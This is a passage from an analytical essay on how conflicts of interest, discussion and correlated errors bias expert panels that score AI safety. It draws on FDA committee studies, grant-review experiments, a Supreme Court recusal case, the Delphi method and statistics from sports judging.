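Scoring panels have the same problem, and there is a formula for it. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of r, a panel of n members is only as precise as a smaller panel of independent members. The size of that smaller panel is the effective number of members:

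effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of the mean. If each member's error has variance s² (a measure of its scatter), the mean of m independent scores has variance s²/m. The mean of n correlated scores has variance s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number.

Five members with r = 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent experts. Adding members helps very little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. At r = 0.5 that limit is 2, so even a panel of 100 counts as fewer than two independent experts. At r = 0.2, five members count as about 2.8, and the limit is 5.

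One can read r as the share of the members' error that comes from a common source. Members may have trained in the same field or heard the same briefing from the developer, and discussion can also make their errors more alike. Once a panel has a few members, diversity of background therefore improves precision more than additional members do.

The formula covers errors that vary from one assessment to the next. A bias that all members share in every assessment, like that of the invented Panel A, doesn't average out, and no combination rule can fix it. If three of five members are biased in the same direction, the median will be too.

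One biased member moves the mean by b/n, whether or not the other members are correlated. But correlation makes it less reassuring when the rest of the panel outvotes someone. At r = 0.5, four members who agree against a fifth count as only 1.6 independent experts.

### What happened on drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs, such as whether to approve them. The agency then makes its own decision. Because members' ties and votes are on record, researchers can work out how a vote would have gone without the members who had ties.

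In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, Lurie and colleagues (2006) reviewed the transcripts of all 221 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting member or consultant declared a conflict of interest. Recusals were rare, at about 1% of attendances. Lurie was not neutral on the subject, since he worked at Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over the disclosure of these conflicts.

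The team analyzed votes from the 76 meetings that had a yes-or-no question about a particular drug, using one question per meeting. The person who entered the votes couldn't see which members had ties. The team compared members with and without ties at the same meeting to separate the effect of a tie from the merits of the drug. A relative risk above 1 means members with ties were more likely to vote for the drug.

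| Member's tie | Meetings compared | Relative risk of voting for the drug | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the drug's maker | 11 | 0.74 | 0.39 to 1.39 |
| To a competitor | 18 | 1.20 | 1.12 to 1.28 |
| To either | 23 | 1.10 | 1.03 to 1.17 |

The result for competitors is surprising because a member paid by a rival might be expected to vote against the drug. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any drug company may reflect a friendly attitude to the industry in general. They add that the FDA may have screened out the members with the largest ties to the drug's own maker. Eleven meetings are also too few to say much about ties to the maker, as the wide interval shows.

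The team then removed everyone with a tie and recounted the votes. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at eight, and stayed the same at four, but the result did not flip at any meeting.

The 31 against eight may be weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because much of the gap could come from simple subtraction. If a committee votes 12 to 0 for a drug and three members have ties, removing them cuts the margin from 12 to 9 even if all three voted on the merits. The count included unanimous meetings, and in some conflict categories up to half the votes were unanimously in favour.

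Lurie's team found that no result flipped when they removed members with ties, but they could test only 76 of the 221 meetings, and only 43 of those had a member with a tie. *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*, in the Los Angeles Times, overstated this finding by reporting that none of the final results in the 221 meetings would have changed. It also reported that supporters of the agency took the study as proof that its policies were working.

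A later and much larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It measured the effect of a tie as an odds ratio, which is the odds that a member with the tie votes for the drug's maker divided by the same odds for a member without ties. The odds are the chance of a yes vote divided by the chance of a no vote. The last column of the table converts each odds ratio into the probability that a member with the tie votes for the maker, assuming that a member without ties is equally likely to vote either way.

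| Member's tie | Odds ratio | p-value | Chance of voting yes, if 50% without a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only to the drug's maker | 1.49 | 0.03 | 60% |
| To the maker and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 54% |
| On an advisory board for the maker only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 83% |

The same researcher put the overall effect of a tie to the maker at about ten percentage points, at a conference panel described in AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*. That estimate fits the first row. The middle row is compatible with no effect. An adviser who works for several rival companies may have little to gain from pleasing one of them.

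On a committee of 13, about the size of those in Lurie's sample, one member's vote decides the result only when the other 12 split evenly. If each of those 12 is equally likely to vote either way, that happens 23% of the time. A tie to the drug's maker that raises the thirteenth member's chance of voting yes from 50% to 60% therefore raises the drug's chance of winning by about 2.3 percentage points. For a member of the maker's advisory board, the increase is 7.5 points. If the other 12 each have an 80% chance of voting yes, they almost never split evenly, and an ordinary tie to the maker adds less than a tenth of a point.

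Three members with an ordinary tie would raise the drug's chance by about seven percentage points in the evenly balanced case. Lurie's sample had 23 meetings with a divided vote and a voter with a tie. Even if all of them had been evenly balanced, an effect of that size would have changed only one or two results. That no result flipped in the sample is therefore weak evidence that ties are harmless.

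Votes by members with conflicts of interest changed the outcome of at least one important meeting. In 2005 an FDA committee considered whether three COX-2 inhibitor painkillers were too risky to stay on the market. Lurie and colleagues report that members who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the members who had conflicts, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three. The meeting fell outside the study's period, and would have been excluded anyway because the FDA had classed it as a meeting on a general issue. Several members with ties voted much the same way on a divided committee, which is the situation where the arithmetic predicts the most damage.

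None of these researchers could assign ties at random. Companies tend to hire people who know the field, and that knowledge may also affect how they vote. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, modelled committee members' skill and bias separately. Members with industry ties were more likely to vote for a drug and also more skilled, and removing the ties had only a small effect on the chance of a yes vote. Cooper and Golec (2019) found a weak positive link between conflicts and votes for approval using the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but a significant negative link using a broader one. They found stronger evidence that members' characteristics, such as expertise, drove the votes.

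Whether the average effect is positive or negative is therefore still in dispute, and the answer seems to depend on what counts as a tie. The result for advisory boards is the hardest to dismiss, because the selection of friendly experts would have to be very strong to produce an effect that large. Even if selection does explain it, the panel still has a member who leans towards the company. The nearest equivalent among AI evaluators is someone who advises a single developer. One such member would also affect an AI panel of three or five more than a committee of 13, because each member has a larger share of the vote.

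### One reviewer on the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is one of the few AI safety assessments that publish how they combine their panel members' grades. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six domains, such as risk assessment and current harms. Each reviewer gave a company one letter grade per domain, using the American scale (an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0 and an F zero). A company's score in a domain is the mean of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the mean of its six domain scores.

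If all seven reviewers grade a domain, one reviewer who raises or lowers a company's grade by a full letter shifts its domain score by 1/7, or 0.14, and its overall score by 1/42, or 0.024. If the same reviewer does this in all six domains, the overall score shifts by 0.14. But not every reviewer graded every domain, so some grades count for more. In a domain with only three reviewers, the same one-letter change would shift the domain score by 0.33 and the overall score by 0.056.

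One biased reviewer probably would not change the order of the top companies, because doing so would take more than a subtle bias. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. With seven reviewers in every domain, one reviewer could bring OpenAI level with Anthropic only by marking Anthropic down by nearly 2.7 grade points in all six domains, or by marking Anthropic down and OpenAI up by about 1.3 each.

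The order is much easier to change lower in the ranking. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, a gap that one reviewer could close by changing a grade in one domain by roughly half a letter.

Small shifts can also change a company's letter grade, because letter grades have thresholds. The scorecard appears to round down, since it gives Anthropic a C+ for 2.66, which is closer to the 2.7 of a B−. Rounding down makes OpenAI's 2.28 a C, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. One reviewer who raised OpenAI by one letter in one domain would probably have closed the gap. The Index is inconsistent about OpenAI's grade, which is a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text of the results. xAI failed with 0.65, just short of the 0.7 needed for a D−. If one reviewer had raised xAI by a total of about two letter grades across the six domains, two companies would have failed instead of three.

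Even a reviewer who wants to mark every company one letter lower can distort the comparison here, because a company that already has an F can't be marked lower. This severity therefore lowers the grades of the leading companies more than those of the weakest ones and narrows the gaps between them.

Reviewers also decide how much each piece of evidence counts. The domain on current harms covers nine indicators, from benchmark results to military use, and the institute set no fixed weights. According to its report, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military use, but reviewers explicitly weighed the issue only for Anthropic. They may have had good reason, because the evidence included a reported link between Anthropic's model and a strike on a school. But if a reviewer applied a standard to only one company, the effect on the grades would be the same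 as a bias against that company.

The Future of Life Institute chose the reviewers for their expertise and absence of conflicts of interest, but concedes that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements. All seven worked from grading sheets compiled by its staff. If a sheet left out an important safeguard or repeated a false claim, every reviewer who relied on it could make the same mistake. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the seven reviewers would count as only 1.75 independent ones. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out the actual correlation, or recalculate the scores with medians to see whether any company's position depends on one reviewer.

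## How bias passes from one member to others in discussion

Deleting a biased member's score corrects the mean only if the other members chose their scores without hearing from that member. In the earlier example, four fair members scored a model 6, 6, 5 and 7 out of 10, and a biased fifth gave it 1. Deleting the 1 brings the mean back to 6.0, above the 5.5 at which the developer treats a model as dangerous. Suppose instead that the biased member speaks before anyone has scored, and each of the others lowers their score by a point. The scores are now 5, 5, 4, 6 and 1. Deleting the 1 raises the mean from 4.2 to only 5.0, so the model still passes.

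More generally, if one member's score is off by b points and each colleague's score moves by a fraction k of that error, deleting the biased member's score still leaves an error of kb. In the example, b is −5 and k is 0.2, so the remaining scores are one point too low. Adding members dilutes the biased member's own score, but it doesn't reduce kb if the new members hear the same speech.

### Ways to sway a panel

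Members who speak early can win over colleagues who haven't made up their minds. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined split votes on an FDA panel for heart and circulatory devices between 1997 and 2005. Seating determined the order in which members spoke, and those who spoke later were more likely to be in the minority. This was true even when everyone voted at once (p = 0.045), so copying earlier votes can't be the whole explanation. The evidence comes from a single panel, and the result for simultaneous votes was barely significant.

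A panel's chair can change members' scores with a single remark. In *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) filmed experienced reviewers as they scored grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1 is the best score and 9 the worst. In one meeting, the three members assigned to an application had each announced a 4. The chair remarked that a 4 was a very good score given the serious concerns they had raised, and all three changed to 5. The assigned reviewers on this panel and on another had both started from an average of 3.0, but on the other panel the application finished at 3.0. The chair may well have been right, but a chair who wanted the application to fail could have made the same remark.

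Specialists have influence because their colleagues have good reason to defer to them. On an NIH panel, usually only three members review an application in detail. They announce their scores, and the others then score it privately but are expected to declare any score outside the announced range. *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) describes the other members' scores as anchored to the announced ones. On a panel of 12, three people therefore largely set the limits for the other nine. If an AI safety panel has only one virologist, its other members may in practice be choosing whether to accept that person's score.

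The member who drafts the report has a different kind of influence, which can begin after scoring ends. Colleagues will probably challenge a false sentence but may not notice a missing finding. Like the auditors Moore and colleagues described, they are only approving someone else's text.

Pressure for consensus can affect members even if nobody on the panel has special authority. In the NIH meetings, Pier's team counted 56 occasions when reviewers explained their own scores and 15 when someone challenged a colleague's. Panels with more challenges had more changes of score (r = 0.98), while the number of explanations was almost uncorrelated with changes (r = 0.11). These correlations rest on eight data points, and reviewers may have challenged the scores that were already most likely to change. If the pattern is real, a biased member would change more scores by repeatedly asking colleagues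 to justify theirs than by defending an unusual score of their own.

### Agreement within panels and between them

The same experiment is useful because several panels assessed the same work. Pier and colleagues recruited 42 reviewers and divided them into four panels of 8 to 12 people. The panels reviewed applications from a pool of 25 real cancer-research applications, with the applicants' identities removed. Three members of a panel scored each application in advance, and the panel then discussed roughly the top-scoring half, spending about 15 minutes on each application.

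The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for systematic disagreement.

| Scores | Agreement within panels | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion, all applications | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| Before discussion, only those later discussed | −0.224 | −0.012 |
| After discussion, assigned reviewers | 0.553 | 0.095 |
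| After discussion, whole panel | 0.665 | −0.052 |

Discussion made members of the same panel agree far more, but it did not increase agreement between panels. For example, three panels' average scores for one application were 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3 before discussion and 2.0, 2.9 and 5.0 after it.

The researchers also conclude that different panels agreed less after discussion. The fall in agreement from 0.231 to −0.052 exaggerates this, because the first figure includes applications that the panels never discussed. For the discussed applications alone, agreement between panels was about zero both before and after discussion. The 12 applications that at least two panels discussed provide better evidence. The average gap between their highest and lowest panel scores grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points, but with so few applications the result was borderline (p = 0.051).

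High agreement within a panel is weak evidence that its scores are valid. If two panels each agree internally but give the same application different scores, at least one of them is wrong. A consensus reported by a developer may therefore reflect the experts' discussion more than the model's safety. Agreement between scores that experts gave privately before meeting, or between panels that had no contact with each other, would be stronger evidence, though the experts could still share a bias.

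Nobody in Pier's panels had a known stake in the outcome, so the experiment shows how far members converge but doesn't test how much one biased member can sway the others. The reviewers also knew that no funding depended on their scores, and every application in the pool eventually won funding, which made the applications harder to tell apart. *NIH peer review* found convergence in real NIH panels too, where reviewers' scores varied considerably less after discussion.

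Other research is less worrying. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among European grant reviewers even before they met. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line. Discussion may therefore matter mainly in close cases, which are also where a developer or regulator most needs the panel's help.

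### Voting in turn and voting together

Until August 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud, one after another, and explained their votes as they went. When the chair of a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx asked Dr Katona to start, Katona replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." The FDA switched to simultaneous voting in 2007, mostly with electronic buttons. Members now state their votes and reasons only after the tally.

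Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the switch to estimate how often members had followed earlier votes against their own judgement. They collected 10,466 votes on 813 questions. Under the old system, in which members voted in turn, committees were unanimous on 48% of questions, compared with 29% under the new one. Members may also agree because the evidence for a drug is clear, so the researchers built a statistical model that also used the order of the votes. They estimated that about half of members were willing to let earlier votes override their own assessment, and that this happened in about 9% of the votes cast in turn. On a committee of 13, that is a little over one vote per question.

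Temporary members were more prone to herding than regular ones (55% versus 38%), which is a concern for AI panels that a developer assembles for a single model. The estimates also suggest that members with a conflict-of-interest waiver were more easily swayed than others, so a member with a conflict may be influenced by colleagues as well as influence them.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* offers a different explanation for the fall in unanimity. It analysed transcripts of 563 FDA committee meetings from 1999 to 2016, using the variety of words spoken to measure the breadth of discussion. After the switch to simultaneous voting, discussions became broader, members put more of their questions to each other, and quieter members took a larger share of the speaking time. Members who can't see their colleagues' votes before casting their own have to find out what those colleagues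 know before the vote. The broader discussion accounted for slightly more than half of the fall in unanimity. The remainder was not statistically significant, but it was nearly half the effect, so herding may also have played a part.

The committees' advice may have improved as well. Under the old system, 6 of the 70 drugs that committees recommended and the FDA approved later left the market for safety or efficacy reasons, compared with 5 of 145 under the new one. Among drugs approved without a boxed warning (the agency's strongest safety label), the share that later received one fell from 14 of 43 to 6 of 68. After the researchers allowed for newer drugs having had less time to fail, the drop in new warnings was statistically significant but the drop in withdrawals was not. But every committee switched at once, so there was no control group, and the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest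 rules over the same period.

False unanimity is harmful because decision-makers trust unanimous votes. The FDA followed unanimous recommendations 97% of the time and majority recommendations 82% of the time. Any AI panel could easily adopt simultaneous voting, which stops members from copying each other's votes but doesn't protect them from biased arguments they heard before voting.

### A judge who should have withdrawn

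The US Supreme Court considered what to do about that kind of influence in *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016). In the 1980s Ronald Castille, then Philadelphia's district attorney, approved a prosecutor's request to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams, who was convicted of murder. Almost three decades later a lower court threw out the death sentence because the prosecutor had suppressed evidence. Castille, by then chief justice of Pennsylvania, refused to step aside, and his court unanimously reinstated the sentence.

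Pennsylvania argued that Castille's vote had made no difference. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that he should have withdrawn and that his participation invalidated the decision whether or not his vote was decisive. According to the majority opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, a judge's vote may have been unneeded only because the judge had persuaded the others. Because judges deliberate in confidence, the court thought it "neither possible nor productive" to ask whether Castille had influenced his colleagues (quoted in Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS*, 2016). The majority added that the appearance of bias in one judge damages the reputation of the whole court.

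This reasoning also weakens the most reassuring finding about drug committees, which is that no outcome changed when Lurie's team recounted the votes. That finding depends on the assumption that the remaining members would have voted the same way if their excluded colleagues had never been in the room. All those meetings took place before the 2007 switch, when members still voted aloud and in turn.

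Safety panels differ from courts, however, because their main purpose is to get the risk right, whereas a defendant has a right to an impartial judge even if a biased one would reach the correct verdict. A real error in a synthesis route is still an error if a biased chemist points it out. Throwing out every assessment that a conflicted expert took part in would also lose useful work in a field with so few experts, and a developer could use the rule to get rid of an unwelcome finding.

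The Supreme Court's reasoning applies best when members discussed their views before recording any scores, nobody kept a record of who argued what, and the conclusion rests on judgement that outsiders can't test. A review team that agrees its wording in private meetings fits that description. The reasoning applies much less well to red-teamers who worked separately and saved their transcripts, because another expert can repeat the attacks. If members recorded private scores before the discussion, an organiser can also see how far each of them moved, which the Supreme Court couldn't do. The court's stricter standard also makes sense when a developer publishes an assessment to reassure the public, because the appearance of impartiality is part of what the developer is offering.

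The remedy in *Williams* was a rehearing without Castille. Pennsylvania objected that his former colleagues might still be influenced by him. The majority agreed, but said that an imperfect remedy was better than none and that the judges might now explore arguments they had felt unable to raise before. A panel assessing AI safety can sometimes reduce this influence further by bringing in new members.

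### The Delphi method

The Delphi method lets experts learn from each other without a meeting. The research institute RAND developed it in the 1950s and used it in an early study of AI and biological weapons. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had teams play the part of attackers and plan a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Experts then graded the plans. In its basic form, the method would work like this for one such plan:

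1. Each grader reads the plan alone and sends a score, with reasons, to a facilitator who doesn't grade.
2. The facilitator sends all the graders a summary of the scores, such as the median and the range, along with the reasons but no names.
3. Each grader privately gives a second score, which may be the same as the first, and explains it if it is still far from the others.
4. The facilitator either runs another round or stops and reports the final median and any remaining disagreement.

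The study is relevant here for its method, because its result is out of date. RAND concluded that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of such an attack. By August 2026, RAND was recommending nine strategies against people who might use AI to design and release a biological weapon, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

In Delphi, nobody speaks first, because every grader commits to a score before seeing anyone else's. Research on financial forecasts suggests that this is worth doing. Olin (2019), the business school of Washington University in St. Louis, describes a study of a website where professionals and amateurs predict company earnings. The crowd's average beat Wall Street's consensus 64% of the time when users couldn't see each other's estimates, and 57% when they could. Users who copied each other contributed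 less information of their own. Earnings forecasts are far easier to check than attack plans, but the reason for keeping first scores private is the same.

Delphi also reduces the pressure for consensus without removing it. Nobody has to defend a score in front of colleagues, but a grader who sees that the median is 6 may still move towards it only to avoid being the odd one out. A chair can't pressure anyone during the scoring, but the facilitator takes over some of the chair's power by deciding how to summarise the graders' reasons. A facilitator who cuts one side's argument to a sentence and passes on the other's in full can bias all the second-round scores.

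A sole specialist keeps most of their influence under Delphi, even though comments are anonymous. If a panel has one virologist, the others can guess who wrote the only comment that mentions viral packaging. Even when they can't identify the specialist, they can be persuaded by a bad argument that they aren't equipped to refute. Delphi also doesn't limit the influence of whoever drafts the final report, or of misleading material that all the graders read at the start.

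The first scores are still useful if an organiser later discovers that one member was biased. In the example at the start of this section, deleting the 1 from the private scores would have restored the mean of 6.0, whatever happened in the second round. But going back to the first scores also discards anything members correctly learned from each other. If a panel publishes both rounds, readers can see how much the result depends on which round is used.

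### Published dissent

A member who disagrees with a panel's report can publish a separate statement. This limits the power of whoever drafts the report, because the dissenter can include a finding that the draft left out. It also reduces the pressure on a panel to agree on wording vague enough for everyone to sign. The system card for Mythos 5.1 did something similar on a small scale by reporting the dissenting chemist's uplift score of 0, though readers can't tell whom to believe from a score without reasons.

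The FDA's procedure comes close to routine published dissent, since every member's vote and explanation goes on the record. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) describes how the agency made the votes simultaneous in 2007 but kept them open, amid controversy over members' conflicts of interest. A secret ballot would have protected members more fully from pressure, but it would have prevented anyone from comparing their votes with their financial ties.

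AI evaluation panels face a similar trade-off in deciding whether to name dissenters. A member who hopes for more work from a developer may hesitate to sign a dissent against it. Publishing the dissent anonymously would help, but on a small panel the developer might guess who wrote it, and readers couldn't check the writer's interests. A biased member can also use a dissent to cast doubt on a sound finding, so dissents need to meet the same standard of evidence as the main report. A vote without reasons explains little. In the Pennsylvania court's decision on Williams, two of the justices agreed with the result but wrote no opinion, so nobody outside the court can tell what persuaded them.

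Dissent also requires someone who still disagrees when the discussion ends. A member whom a biased colleague has persuaded will sign the report in good faith.

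## Finding bias in the scores

A search for bias should start with the scores that members recorded privately before the discussion, because discussion can hide a member's bias by spreading it to others. These scores can show how far a member differs from colleagues, and whether the difference is larger when the member has a tie to the developer. They can't show who is right unless the correct answer is known.

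### What agreement statistics can show

Experts often disagree even when judging the same thing by the same guidelines. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses to conversations about severe mental illness, self-harm and emotional reliance on AI. They agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI called fair reliability. The clinicians belonged to a network that OpenAI had built, and if they all leaned towards the company, the agreement figure would not show it. The figure is still a useful baseline, because it suggests that experts doing this kind of work ordinarily differ on about one verdict in four.

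Suppose a new member and a colleague each judge the same 40 responses, and members normally agree 74% of the time. Their agreement would usually fall between 60% and 88% by chance alone, so agreeing on only 26 of the 40 (65%) is not unusual. The direction of the disagreements is more informative. If the two disagree on 12 responses and the new member is more lenient on 11 of them, a split that lopsided would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The two clearly have different standards, but the colleague may be too harsh rather than the new member too lenient.

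Plain percentages can also mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two members who each call 90% of responses safe would agree 82% of the time even if they handed out their verdicts at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two raters:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two clinicians agree on 74% of responses and each calls half of them desirable, kappa is 0.48. If each calls 80% of them desirable, chance agreement rises to 68% and kappa falls to 0.19. OpenAI published only the percentages of agreement, which are compatible with either value.

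Krippendorff's alpha, which Pier and colleagues used for grant panels, makes a similar correction for any number of raters. It can be calculated when some scores are missing, and it can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones. For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between cases. One version ignores differences in how harsh the members are, and another counts them as error. If one member gives four plans 2, 4, 6 and 8 and another gives them 4, 6, 8 and 10, the first version is a perfect 1 and the second is 0.77. A large gap between the two versions is a sign that some members are harsher than others.

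None of these statistics identifies which member caused a low figure or shows whether the developer's identity affected the scores. They also stay high when every member has the same bias, as in the invented Panel A.

### Separating severity from bias

To find out whether a tie affects a member's scores, an analyst needs cases where the member has a tie and cases where they don't. The model is a version of the one from the beginning:

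score = case + severity + extra shift if the member has a tie + noise

Everyone on the panel scores the same case, so comparing a member's score with colleagues' scores cancels out the first term. Suppose five members rate danger from 0 to 10, and one of them has a tie to one developer.

| | Member's average | Average of the other four | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with a tie | 3.0 | 5.0 | −2.0 |
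| Cases without a tie | 5.5 | 6.0 | −0.5 |

The member is half a point more lenient than the others on cases without a tie, which is a difference in severity. The gap is 1.5 points wider on cases with a tie, so the estimated bias is −1.5.

The precision of this estimate depends on the noise in the scores. Suppose the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1.5, and there are four cases of each kind. The gap on a single case then has a variance of 1.5² × (1 + 1/4), or 2.81, where the 1 comes from the member's own noise and the 1/4 from the average of four colleagues. Averaging over four cases cuts the variance to 0.70, and subtracting one such average from another doubles it to 1.41, which gives a standard error of about 1.2. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from −3.8 to +0.8. That range includes a very large bias in the developer's favour, no bias and a slight bias against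 the developer, so the scores don't establish whether the member is biased.

Even if the member really is biased by 1.5 points, an analysis with four cases of each kind has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. The estimate would also have to exceed 2.3 points to be statistically significant, so any bias of this size that the analysis did detect would look worse than it was. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the panel needs about 20 cases of each kind. More generally, for a panel of five:

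cases of each kind = 19.6 / (bias / noise)²

Adding panel members doesn't greatly reduce the number of cases required. Even with an unlimited number of colleagues, it would fall only from 20 to 16, because most of the noise comes from the member under suspicion.

AI assessments rarely supply this much data. If every reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index graded everything, a reviewer with a tie to one of the nine companies would give six grades to that company and 48 to the others. That is enough to detect a bias reliably only if the bias is at least about 1.3 times as large as the noise in a single grade. Even that estimate is optimistic, because a reviewer's general impression of a company may affect all six of its grades. Twenty transcripts from one model are weak evidence about a scoring panel for the same reason.

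Testing every reviewer against every company would produce more false positives. Seven reviewers and nine companies make 63 pairs, so at the usual 5% threshold about three of them would look suspicious even if nobody were biased. An analyst should therefore decide before seeing the scores which ties to test.

The −1.5 also measures bias only relative to the other four members. The estimate shrinks to −1.1 if one of them has the same tie and the same bias, and to zero if all four do. Expertise could also produce the whole 1.5 points without any bias, if all of that developer's cases involve viruses and the member is the only virologist on the panel.

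### National bias in sports judging

Sports federations have the data that AI panels lack. They publish thousands of scores, and anyone can check whether a judge is tied to an athlete by nationality. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, applied essentially the same model to 29,383 scores by 55 judges in freeski halfpipe, where skiers do tricks in a channel of snow and judges mark each run out of 100.

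Up to 2018, judges in women's competitions scored compatriots' runs 0.58 points higher on average than the rest of the panel did. Adjusting for each judge's severity in each season reduced the gap to 0.38, so severity probably accounted for about a third of the raw difference. In men's competitions, the same adjustment reduced the gap from 0.43 to 0.34. In a simpler check on panels of five, judges gave their compatriots the highest score 28% of the time, compared with the 20% expected of an unbiased judge.

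An analyst who ignores severity can also accuse the wrong judge. *Assessing Judging Bias* (Emerson, Seltzer and Lin, 2009) studied diving at the 2000 Olympics. According to Fox News' *Removing judges' bias proves to be Olympic-size challenge*, Emerson found that a Chinese judge who marked every diver generously showed the least national bias. But his scores were more likely to be thrown out as extreme than those of judges who favoured one country. "If you do an incorrect analysis, you think he's guilty as sin," Emerson said. *National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) reviewed 34 statistical studies of whether judges favour compatriots and found that 17 hadn't allowed for severity.

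The more careful studies in Braeunig's review mostly found favouritism, ranging from 13% to 50% of the typical spread between judges' scores for the same performance. In men's halfpipe it was 16%. The formula for a panel of five shows how hard it would be to find biases of this size on an AI panel, if the spread between judges is a fair proxy for noise.

| Bias as a share of the noise | Cases of each kind needed |
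|---|---|
| 100% (the worked example) | 20 |
| 50% (the top of Braeunig's range) | 78 |
| 16% (men's halfpipe) | 770 |
| 13% (the bottom of Braeunig's range) | 1,160 |

Bias may be larger in AI assessment than in ski judging, because a ski judge can't easily ignore a fall. In Murrie's experiment, the scores that psychologists on opposing sides gave on the PCL-R differed by about 0.7 standard deviations after one meeting with a lawyer. If a single panel member's bias were that large, 40 cases of each kind would be enough to detect it.

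Averages can also hide a few very biased judges. Science Norway reports that ski-jumping judges from one country favoured compatriots by 0.22 points, while scores for the same jump typically differ by about 0.3 points. Small biases can still matter in a close contest. The University of Amsterdam's *Do preferences rather than performance decide who becomes an Olympic champion?* (2022) estimates the bias in ski jumping at 0.3 style points or more, enough to change almost 20% of final rankings.

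Judges who know their scores may be checked can also save their favouritism for the scores that matter most. Braeunig cites evidence that some judges favour compatriots with a real chance of a medal and mark down those without one, so that their average looks fair. In men's halfpipe, the bias before 2019 was 0.64 points in finals and 0.21 in qualifying rounds. Other studies found no such pattern, and many of those that did had not tested it statistically. But if a member of an AI panel took off 1.5 points only on the quarter of cases near a danger threshold, their average bias would be less than 0.4, which would take more than 300 cases of each kind to detect. Analysing the cases near the threshold separately would be better.

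### How colleagues and rules change the picture

Other panel members may notice a colleague's bias and react to it. *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (Zitzewitz, 2006) found that ski-jumping judges compensate for each other's national bias. Zitzewitz (2014) explains in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* that a jumper with a compatriot on the panel gets a higher score from that judge and slightly lower scores from the other four, and ends up no better off. In figure skating, the other judges also raise their scores, which he takes as evidence of vote trading.

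Later researchers have disputed the ski-jumping result. Braeunig cites a study by Bouwens and colleagues in which the other judges reinforced the bias, though the effect was statistically significant only without spectators. In an earlier study, Krumer's team suggested that home advantage explained much of the apparent reaction.

Such reactions would distort the estimate of a member's bias, regardless of what happens in ski jumping. Suppose one member of a panel of five scores a developer one point too high.

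| How the other four react | Measured gap | Error in the panel's mean |
|---|---|---|
| They don't | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| Each lowers their score by 0.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Each raises their score by 0.25 | 0.75 | +0.4 |

The gap between a biased member's scores and the other members' scores is smallest when the bias does the most damage, because the others have moved their scores toward the biased member's. The gap is larger when the others have offset the bias, so an analyst who looks only at the gap would worry most about the panel that had corrected itself. To detect how the others reacted, the analyst has to compare their scores for the developer concerned with and without the biased colleague on the panel. Few AI panels meet often enough for that comparison.

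Rules can change judges' behaviour too. From the 2018/19 season, halfpipe panels discarded the highest and lowest scores, and the official results showed which ones. The average bias fell from 0.37 points to 0.13, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Krumer and colleagues conclude that the new rule made judges more honest. They may be right, but the fall was not statistically significant. The federation also introduced an automatic alert for unusually large gaps between judges at around the same time, and no similar competition kept the old rule for comparison. The spread of scores for each run did not shrink after the change, so judges don't seem to have simply started copying each other.

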